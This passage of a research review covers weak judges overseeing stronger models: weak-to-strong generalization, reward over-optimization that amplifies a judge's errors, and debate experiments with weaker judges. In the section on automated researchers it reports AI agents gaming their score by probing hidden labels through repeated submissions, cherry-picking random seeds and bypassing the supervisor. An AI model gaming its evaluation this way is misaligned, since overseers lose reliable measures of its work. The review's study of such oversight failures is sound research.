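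The 40% in the example is realistic for multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with about 13% and 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The figure on GSM8K was nearer one in six, possibly because problems with open numerical answers leave more ways to be wrong.

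#### What training does with a wrong answer key

Training can make matters worse than the table suggests. On a problem that the judge gets wrong, correct answers earn 0 and only the judge's wrong answer earns 1. Suppose the player gives the correct answer 90% of the time and the judge's wrong answer 1% of the time, and GRPO samples groups of eight. About one group in 13 contains the judge's wrong answer. If it appears once, its advantage is +2.65, while each of the other seven answers, most of them correct, gets −0.38. In all the other groups, every answer earns 0, so those groups have no effect. Training therefore makes the judge's wrong answer more common, and it then appears in more groups.

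If the player never makes the judge's mistake on a problem, the mistake does no harm there, but the player also learns nothing from that problem. A very large gap could therefore be less harmful than a moderate one, but the judge could not teach the player anything beyond the judge's own level.

A player that maximized this reward would give the judge's answer to every problem, so its accuracy would equal the judge's. For the player Kenton and colleagues trained, this ceiling would be 66.7%, below the 72.6% it reached under the ordinary judge. Its accuracy later fell from that peak, though, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. If the judge solved each problem several times and accepted its most common answer, the ceiling would probably rise a little.

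#### Tests with judges that can't solve the task

Zhou tested commit-first judging, in which the judge commits to its own solution first, with weak judges on 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, the judge chose among them, and hidden tests determined which programs worked. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, its approval of the chosen programs exceeded their true success rate by 0.588, and committing first raised the excess to 0.637. When Qwen3-8B was the judge, committing first lowered the excess from 0.378 to 0.227. The remedy failed for the judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong, even though that judge was the same model as the player. This fits the view that the judge's own errors matter more than the gap, because the remedy's success depended on whether the judge could do the task.

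Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, ran a test with more capable models. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs over 12 rounds, building each new round on the best two programs from the previous one. Half of a program's score came from tests that the search could use and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

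On one task, merging overlapping intervals, the ordinary judge let through 90 faulty programs in one run and 93 in the other. It quoted the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. With commit-first judging, both counts fell to 0. On another task, parsing written durations, where the judge's own solution was wrong, the counts rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. One run ended with programs that passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, exactly the score of the judge's solution, while the evaluation score was 0.99.

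The duration task comes closest of these tests to a case where the player outperforms its judge. Both runs under the ordinary judge eventually produced fully correct programs, while the judge, Opus, failed the task in all three of its separate attempts. Opus is the larger and more expensive of the two models, so its general ability would not have revealed the problem. On the interval task, a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, let through only 4 faulty programs under the ordinary method. Haiku solved that task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in one of three.

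That last figure also makes the success on the interval task less convincing. Gozel recorded Opus committing to a correct solution, but a judge that succeeds once in three attempts could easily have committed to a wrong one. Only two of the four tasks left any room for exploitation, and each condition had at most two runs. Gozel recommends checking beforehand whether the judge can solve the task. This costs pennies, but developers need a way to check the judge's solutions, and they lack one for many of the tasks where they rely on a judge.

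#### Giving up the advantage of checking

Commit-first judging also makes no use of the possibility that checking may be easier than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult math solutions, three models marked their own work step by step. On most problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share they had written correctly. A judge that only compares final answers with its own can't use this skill, and it will reject a correct solution that it could have followed but couldn't have found itself.

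Ordinary judges also lose some of this advantage, because they often work out a reference answer without being asked. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) separated the questions that a judge could answer from those it couldn't. GPT-4o had to pick the more correct of two answers, mostly to business and finance questions. They measured its agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With its own answer as a reference, GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on those it had answered wrongly. On the second group, it scored 0.28 with no reference, which was within the margin of error of the 0.14, and 0.80 with a correct answer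 written by a person. GPT-4o could therefore compare answers well, but on those questions it lacked a correct answer to compare them with.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weaker judge's verdicts become less informative as the player's lead over the judge grows. A commit-first judge in effect writes an answer key, and the player trains on it, including its mistakes. The argument that the player's accuracy can't exceed the judge's assumes that the player learns those mistakes as readily as the correct answers.

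## The case that a strong model can learn more than its weak supervisor knows

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often ends up more accurate than the labels. This effect, known as weak-to-strong generalization, is the main reason to doubt that a judge's accuracy caps its player's performance. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI found it in almost every pairing they tried, using models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of ten million (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023).

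In these experiments, the weaker model is the supervisor and the stronger model is the student. The supervisor does part of a judge's work, but it labels the data before the student trains and never scores the student's outputs.

### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues wanted a present-day stand-in for people overseeing systems more capable than themselves. For each task they took three steps:

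1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels to make the supervisor. Its accuracy is the floor.
2. The supervisor labeled new examples, and they fine-tuned a large model on those labels. This student's accuracy is the result.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

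A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1, or 100%. In a side experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time. A student built on a newer vision model reached 64.2%, and its ceiling was 74.9%:

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 42%

A second, less capable student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 58%, because its ceiling was just 63.7%. A student can therefore have a high PGR even when its improvement is small.

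The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task.

| Task | What the student predicts | PGR | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | One of two labels, such as true or false | Above 20% even for very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap is small | PGR falls |
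| ChatGPT reward modeling | Which response people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low |

The last row matters most for self-play, because developers use reward models to score other models' outputs. Weak labels were least effective for training a better judge.

Burns and colleagues could often improve on plain fine-tuning. On the language benchmarks, they added a "confidence loss", a training term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, though for smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. For reward modeling, they first fine-tuned the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR. Training a series of intermediate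 models helped on chess but made little difference on the language benchmarks and none on reward modeling.

### Why a student can surpass its labels

Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the student already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the labels mainly indicate which task to perform. With five examples in a prompt, their largest models did many of the language tasks about as well as they did after fine-tuning, which suggests that the knowledge was easy to bring out.

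But training still pushes the student to match the wrong labels along with the right ones. Whether it learns the errors depends on whether it can predict them. Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If its errors are random, then 70% of the labels are right for every kind of question the student can recognize. The student fits those labels best by giving the right answer a probability of 70%, so it prefers the right answer and its accuracy can approach 100%. If the supervisor's errors are instead exactly the 30% of questions that are long, the student fits the labels best by getting those questions wrong too, and its accuracy stays at 70%.

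Burns and colleagues tested both extremes in a simplified experiment on science questions. Students trained on labels with random errors became much more accurate than the labels. Students that could exactly reproduce the supervisor's decisions barely improved on the supervisor. In another test, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's answer, which made it trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and even with the confidence loss it fell from about 80% to 5%.

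Real supervisors fall between these extremes. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer, but Burns and colleagues doubt that this would hold for human supervisors, because a model that has read enormous amounts of human writing may find human mistakes easy to predict. The students' pretraining data may also have contained material close to the benchmark questions, making the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. The vision experiment is some evidence against that, because its students were pretrained only on unlabeled images.

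A student can also correct its supervisor's errors early in training and copy them later. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language benchmarks and 5 on reward modeling, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a mathematical model of a simple neural network. With plenty of data, the student corrected labels early in training, but further training could make it worse.

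*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the student's expected gain to its misfit, which is how far its predictions differ from the supervisor's. In a small invented case, the correct output for two similar examples is 1, and the supervisor gives 0.6 and 1.2. A student that can't tell the examples apart learns the average, 0.9. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.10 and the student's is 0.01. The improvement, 0.09, equals the mean squared difference between the two models. Disagreement helps here because the student has averaged out the supervisor's errors. A student that departed from the labels at random would only get worse.

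### How the size of the gap affects the gain

In Burns and colleagues' results, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less on chess. Later work hasn't produced a single rule either. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trained models to give responses that people prefer. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more under a supervisor of its own size than under a 1.5-billion one, as expected if better supervisors give better labels. A 3-billion supervisor with a 7-billion student also produced larger gains than a 1.5-billion supervisor with a 3-billion student, which the paper attributes to the larger student. However, that pairing also had a larger supervisor, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

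How the supervisor and student differ may matter as much as how much they differ. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which the student's gain grows as the two become less similar. This fits the account of copying above, because a student that represents the task differently should be less able to reproduce its supervisor's errors. Two models from one family could therefore differ greatly in size and still make the same mistakes.

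*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that a student learns best from an intermediate number of supervisor-labeled examples. It cites large experiments on language models in which adding more of these examples eventually eliminated the student's gain over its supervisor, even when the student had far more capacity. With unlimited examples, a student flexible enough to fit every label would reproduce its supervisor exactly, so its PGR would be zero.

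### Imitating labels and searching for reward

None of these students was trained to earn a high score from its supervisor. A student that imitates fixed labels encounters each error only as often as it occurs in the data. A player trained on a judge's reward writes new answers at every step, and training makes the answers that the judge overrates more common.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Before training, a player's answers to a set of problems fall into three groups:

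- 40% are correct, and the judge gives them a score of 0.8.
- 0.1% are wrong in a way that the judge finds especially convincing, and it gives them a score of 1.
- 59.9% are wrong in other ways, and the judge gives them a score of 0.

Suppose the developer samples 10,000 answers once, keeps those that score at least 0.8, and trains the player to imitate them. The kept answers include 4,000 correct ones and 10 wrong ones. A perfect imitator would be wrong about once in 400 answers.

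Now suppose the developer uses the same judge's scores as the reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(T × score)

where T is larger when the penalty is weaker.

| T | Correct answers | Convincing wrong answers | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
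| 0 (no training) | 40% | 0.1% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 0.80 |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 2% | 98% | nearly 1 |

The judge makes the same errors in both cases, but the imitator is wrong 0.25% of the time, while the player under a weak enough penalty is almost always wrong. The average score the judge gives keeps rising as the penalty weakens. As with best-of-n, the damage depends on the convincing wrong answers scoring higher than the correct ones. If both scored 0.8, the wrong ones would stay at about one in 400 however weak the penalty.

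Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but did not train anything on the scores, and they listed robustness to such optimization as an open problem. A reward model that recovered most of the gap could still make rare errors that a player would find.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, compared the two uses of a supervisor more directly. Direct preference optimization, the algorithm from Zhou's self-judging experiment, used the supervisor's unreliable comparisons between answers to push the model toward the preferred ones. The alternative used the comparisons only to decide whether to replace a training example with an answer the model had written, then retrained the model from scratch by imitation. Imitation did better, whether the supervisors were language models or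 people working under time limits. It allowed large changes to the model without the over-optimization that hampered direct preference optimization. The supervisor still selected some of the model's own answers, so this form of imitation involves a little search.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on an imperfect reward. In several settings, answers whose reward had gone up were more likely than answers overall to fail a check against ground truth. Training in those settings selectively reinforced the reward's errors, as in the example.

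Reinforcement learning on poor rewards can still work. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards that models generated without correct answers. Success depended mostly on what the model had learned beforehand, especially whether its written reasoning supported its answers. Where training had failed, it succeeded only after the model was first fine-tuned on step-by-step reasoning. As in weak-to-strong generalization, a weak signal could bring out abilities the model already had.

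### Training the supervisor on debates

A developer can also use the strong model to improve the supervisor's labels. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of Qwen-14B argue for opposite answers over three turns. They then trained four Qwen-7B models on correctly labeled examples with the debate transcripts added. They averaged the four models' predictions and used the results as labels to train a Qwen-14B student. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had already given a weak model the debaters' final arguments before it labeled data, but Lang and colleagues also trained the weak models on the debates.

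| Dataset | Floor | Student, ordinary labels | Student, debate labels | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% → 76% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% → 69% |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% → 57% |
| AnthropicHH (human preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% → 70% |

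The increases in PGR look large because the gaps are only 2 to 4 points. On AnthropicHH, a PGR of 70% corresponds to 50.2% accuracy, and guessing gives 50%, so we can learn little about debate from that result. On the other three datasets, debate added 0.6 to 1.1 points of accuracy.

Much of the benefit came from combining several debates. On SciQ, a single weak model with one set of transcripts raised the PGR only from 44% to 50%, and four models sharing the same transcripts raised it to 53%. It reached 76% when each of the four had transcripts from different debates. Consultancy did no better than ordinary labels on SciQ. Debates longer than three turns lowered accuracy, apparently because the debaters lost track of long transcripts.

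The floor in the table is a supervisor that never saw a debate, so a higher PGR can come from better labels as well as from the student surpassing them. Lang and colleagues didn't train the debaters to win, so nothing pushed them to find arguments that mislead the weak models. The result supports using debate to inform a weak supervisor, but the experiment didn't test whether players that learn from the supervisor's verdicts would mislead it.

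### Critiques instead of labels

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the weak model a smaller role. The weak model only comments on the strong model's answer, for instance by pointing out a missing condition, and the strong model then revises the answer. In a test without training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of 60 competition math problems and Qwen3-8B solved 72%. With the smaller model's critiques, the larger one solved 75%, a gain of two problems.

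To make such gains last, Jin and colleagues trained the strong model to answer as if it had seen the weak model's critique. For each question, the strong model wrote eight answers, the weak model criticized each one, and the strong model revised them. The researchers kept a critique if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the strong model so that its word probabilities without the critique moved closer to those it had with the critique.

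Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, improved its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 61.6% to a best of 68.7%. Qwen3-4B rose from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 held-out science questions after six rounds of training, but fell to 39.3% after ten.

The method relies on correct answers, because it discards critiques that lead to wrong revisions. This filtering removes much of the harm a misleading supervisor could do, but it isn't possible on tasks that nobody can check. It is also unclear how much the critiques themselves contributed on IFEval. With 16 attempts per problem and no training, Phi-4 met the instructions at least once on 77.8% of problems without critiques and on 90.8% with them. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused a critique that had made a correct answer worse, wherever they could find one, the figure was still 88.0%, so most of the gain may have come from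 the chance to revise. On science questions, however, harmful critiques eliminated the gain.

Jin and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Yang and colleagues that strong models behaved as their weak supervisors wanted on questions the supervisors understood, but remained misaligned on questions the supervisors didn't understand. The average PGR could be high despite this failure if the supervisor understands most of the test questions.

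### AI agents searching for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to raise PGR. A supervisor with half a billion parameters was used to train a student with 4 billion to predict which chat response people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

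One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. The estimate is based on how confident the supervisor was and how consistently the student disagrees with the label across several versions of the prompt. The student then trains on the corrected labels. Like the confidence loss, but in a more elaborate way, this method uses what the student already knows to identify its supervisor's likely mistakes.

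Some methods transferred better than others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding, while the second-best recovered 75% on math and made coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it added half a point, which was within the noise.

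The agents in this study were searching for a high score, and they exploited the scoring. Because they could submit predictions as often as they liked, some changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs against their own tests and ignored the supervisor. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The score the agents exploited came from correct labels, with no weak judge involved.

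## How competent a weak judge must be before debate helps it

If debate works as its supporters hope, a judge weaker than the debaters should reach more accurate verdicts after reading a debate than before, even if nobody has trained the debaters against that judge. Experiments since 2024 have found that some judges improve in this way and others don't. Those that don't are often the weakest, which suggests that a judge needs some minimum competence to use a debate. But the weakest judge in an experiment is usually also the furthest behind the debaters, so the same results could mean that the gap in ability between judge and debaters was too large.

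### Judges that couldn't see the text

The clearest early success came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a long science-fiction story from the QuALITY dataset and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge picked an answer without seeing the story. The debaters could quote from it, and a program marked the quotes that were genuine.

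| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

Khan and colleagues say that their strong and weak models differed only in access to information, not in ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that in this experiment the quotes alone helped the judge more than quotes and arguments together. Debate is meant to solve a different problem. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments that people could read in full without being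 able to tell whether it was right.

### Mixed results when nothing was hidden

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues added tasks, such as logic puzzles, grade-school math and graduate-level science, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. Debate beat consultancy on the text-only tasks, but consultancy was an easy baseline because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The judge answering alone is a harder baseline for debate to beat.

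| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. It was the only judge that debate didn't help on the hidden-text tasks, where quotes made judging easier. The researchers set aside the result for Gemini 1.5 Pro because that judge wasn't weaker than the debaters.

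The researchers read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information. These debates had no capability gap between the debaters and the judge, so such a gap can't explain the errors.

### Five pairings with a critic that may agree

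Elasky and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to avoid both the hidden text and the easy baseline. The proposer writes its own answer, and the critic reads it and states whether it agrees, so neither has to argue for an answer it considers wrong. Both then give further speeches, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic.

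The table gives the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. The scores come from a longer account of the work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Task | Player (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 0.766 | 0.906 |
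| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in the top three rows and made no significant difference in the other two. For the larger Qwen pairing, giving the judge simpler instructions raised consultancy's score and reduced debate's gain to 7 points, which was still significant.

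Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. In the three pairings that gained, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected correct answers about as often as before. For training, this is more useful than accepting more correct answers, because every wrong answer the judge accepts earns a reward. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since a second independent consultant on the programming problems didn't close the gap with debate.

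### What the critic knows and what the judge checks

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims for itself.

For gpt-oss, the critic scored slightly below a judge that had read only the problem and the proposed answer. For the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic beat that baseline by only 0.7 points, so neither critic could help its judge much. In the other three pairings, the judge came within 3 points of the critic's score after reading its critique.

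The researchers reviewed the judges' written reasoning to find out whether the judges had checked the claims. The next table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked something out for itself.

| Judge | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
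| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The bottom two judges did much less checking when a critic took part. They tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it.

The evidence for the critic's advantage is stronger than the evidence for checking. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show that a judge needs to check claims when the critic has an advantage. Later figures in the post also make the role of checking less clear. Qwen3.5-35B's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. That drop is larger than for gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3.5-35B supposedly checked almost everything.

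Part of the drop occurs because problems that mislead the critic are also harder for the judge. Still, Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. The table's checking rates cover only correct verdicts, and a judge can work through its own derivation and still adopt the critic's conclusion. If the judge's gain comes from deferring to a better-informed critic, it would disappear with a critic that had a reason to mislead the judge.

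### Rebuttals made no difference

In the three pairings that gained, removing every speech after the critic's opening changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts, and scores with and without rebuttals did not differ significantly. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three turns to one. A single critique therefore takes much less compute and works about as well, at least for players that haven't trained on the verdicts. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals matter in training.

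This result fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which the later rounds matter most. In the prime-counting game, each round halves the range in dispute until the judge has one number to check. These experiments don't make the debaters narrow their dispute in that way, so a rebuttal may only restate the disagreement. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of loosely structured debate.

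Debate can even make a judge less accurate. In an earlier version of their experiment, Elasky and Nakasako had two copies of GPT-5 each propose a program and defend it. When both programs were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after two separate consultancies. The researchers think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. A critic that can reject an answer without defending one of its own avoids this problem.

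### Math and the choice of baseline

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairings on competition math, with more than 700 problems each. These results depend heavily on the baseline.

| Player and judge | Judge sees only the answer | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 0.709 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
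| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.625 |

Debate beat open consultancy by 15.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing and by 6.4 for gpt-oss. The researchers count both as successes, bringing the total to five of eight. But all three judges did worse with consultancy than when they read the answer alone, because the proposer's defense led them to accept more wrong answers.

The judge that sees only the answer is arguably the better baseline, because a developer can choose not to ask the proposer for a defense. Against that baseline, debate gained 4.9 points for the larger Qwen pairing, made no difference for gpt-oss, and lost 5 points for the smaller Qwen pairing. The gains in the other domains hold up better. Debate beat the answer alone by 15 to 19 points on the puzzles, and on programming for the larger Qwen pairing.

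### Two objections from Julian Michael

Michael, who has run debate experiments himself, raised two objections in the comments on the post. One was that macro-F1 may favor debate, because it rewards judges that accept and reject about equally often. Suppose half of all answers are correct and two judges guess at random. If one accepts 50% of answers and the other 90%, their macro-F1 scores are

50% accepted: (0.50 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.50

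90% accepted: (0.64 + 0.17) / 2 = 0.40

The two judges' scores differ by 10 points even though neither judge knows anything. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept, and that alone could make it score worse.

Elasky and colleagues replied that the effect was small in their data. On programming, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing accepted 79% of answers after debate and 86% after consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 49.8% and 48.7%, a difference of about 1 point, whereas the measured difference was 14 points. They also recalculated the gains using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A judge that guesses scores 50% on this measure however often it accepts.

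| Gain of debate over open consultancy, in points | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, puzzles | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus, puzzles | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Larger Qwen pairing, programming | 14.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Larger Qwen pairing, math | 15.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss, math | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

All five gains remain statistically significant on every measure, and the other three pairings still have none. Michael's objection does apply to the larger Qwen pairing on math, where more than half the gain disappears under balanced accuracy.

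Michael also objected that the setup isn't adversarial. A critic that may agree with the proposer resembles an assistant to the judge, and he thinks research on overseeing more capable systems should test players with opposed interests. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and called their format collaborative. They plan to train players in a fully opposed version and in a mixed one, where players would compete for reward when they disagree and both would lose reward if they agreed on a wrong verdict.

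The critics in these experiments had no incentive to mislead the judge, so the gains show that a weaker judge can benefit from a more capable adviser, but not that competition would keep the adviser honest.

### When checking facts makes a judge worse

A judge that checks claims needs to choose the right ones to check. In a small experiment posted on a forum, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented worlds, with one copy assigned the wrong answer. Both debaters had a page-long description of the world, but the judge didn't. The judge could ask another model, which had the description, whether the text supported a particular claim.

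| Claims the judge could check | Wrong side wins, 70B judge | Wrong side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges made more mistakes when they could check a few claims than when they could check none. With 20 checks, the 70B judge made no mistakes in 39 debates.

When checking turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the two judges tended to fail for different reasons. In about 60% of these cases for the larger judge, the fact-checker had wrongly contradicted a claim that was true or nearly true. For example, the judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute", and the fact-checker answered no, although the text confirmed the payment and didn't mention a dispute. This is mostly a flaw in the fact-checker. In about 80% of these cases for the smaller judge, the judge had confirmed a true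 but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of that debater's argument.

The smaller judge's typical mistake suggests that competence includes knowing which claims the answer depends on. Counting how often a judge checks claims is therefore an imperfect measure, since a judge could check one in every debate and still be misled. But the experiment can't show how much the debates helped, because the judges never chose between the two answers without reading a debate. The 70B judge's very low error rate may mean the correct answers were easy to recognize.

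### The same debaters with many judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested the widest range of judges so far. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
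|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma-3-4B and people were statistically significant. Two other small open models also became less accurate, though not significantly.

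Gemma-3-4B started with far more correct answers than the people did, but was no better than guessing after the debates. Knowing the subject beforehand isn't enough. A judge also has to weigh the new arguments without abandoning the answers it already had right.

The improvement among people is less impressive than it looks. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain why the group's accuracy began below 50%. Switching to guessing would have raised it to about 50%, and that rise alone is roughly half of the measured gain. People who heard from a single consultant didn't improve, but that group started at 51%, so guessing wouldn't have raised its score.

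The strongest models had little room to improve, because they already answered most questions correctly. Carro and colleagues partly removed this limit by instructing models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, but GPT-5.2's barely changed. None of the small open models improved significantly in any version of the experiment.

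These results suggest that small models lack something a judge needs, but among larger models the benefit of debate isn't closely related to general ability. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate in the ordinary version and didn't improve when instructed to hold beliefs, while the older GPT-4o did.

### A minimum level or a maximum gap?

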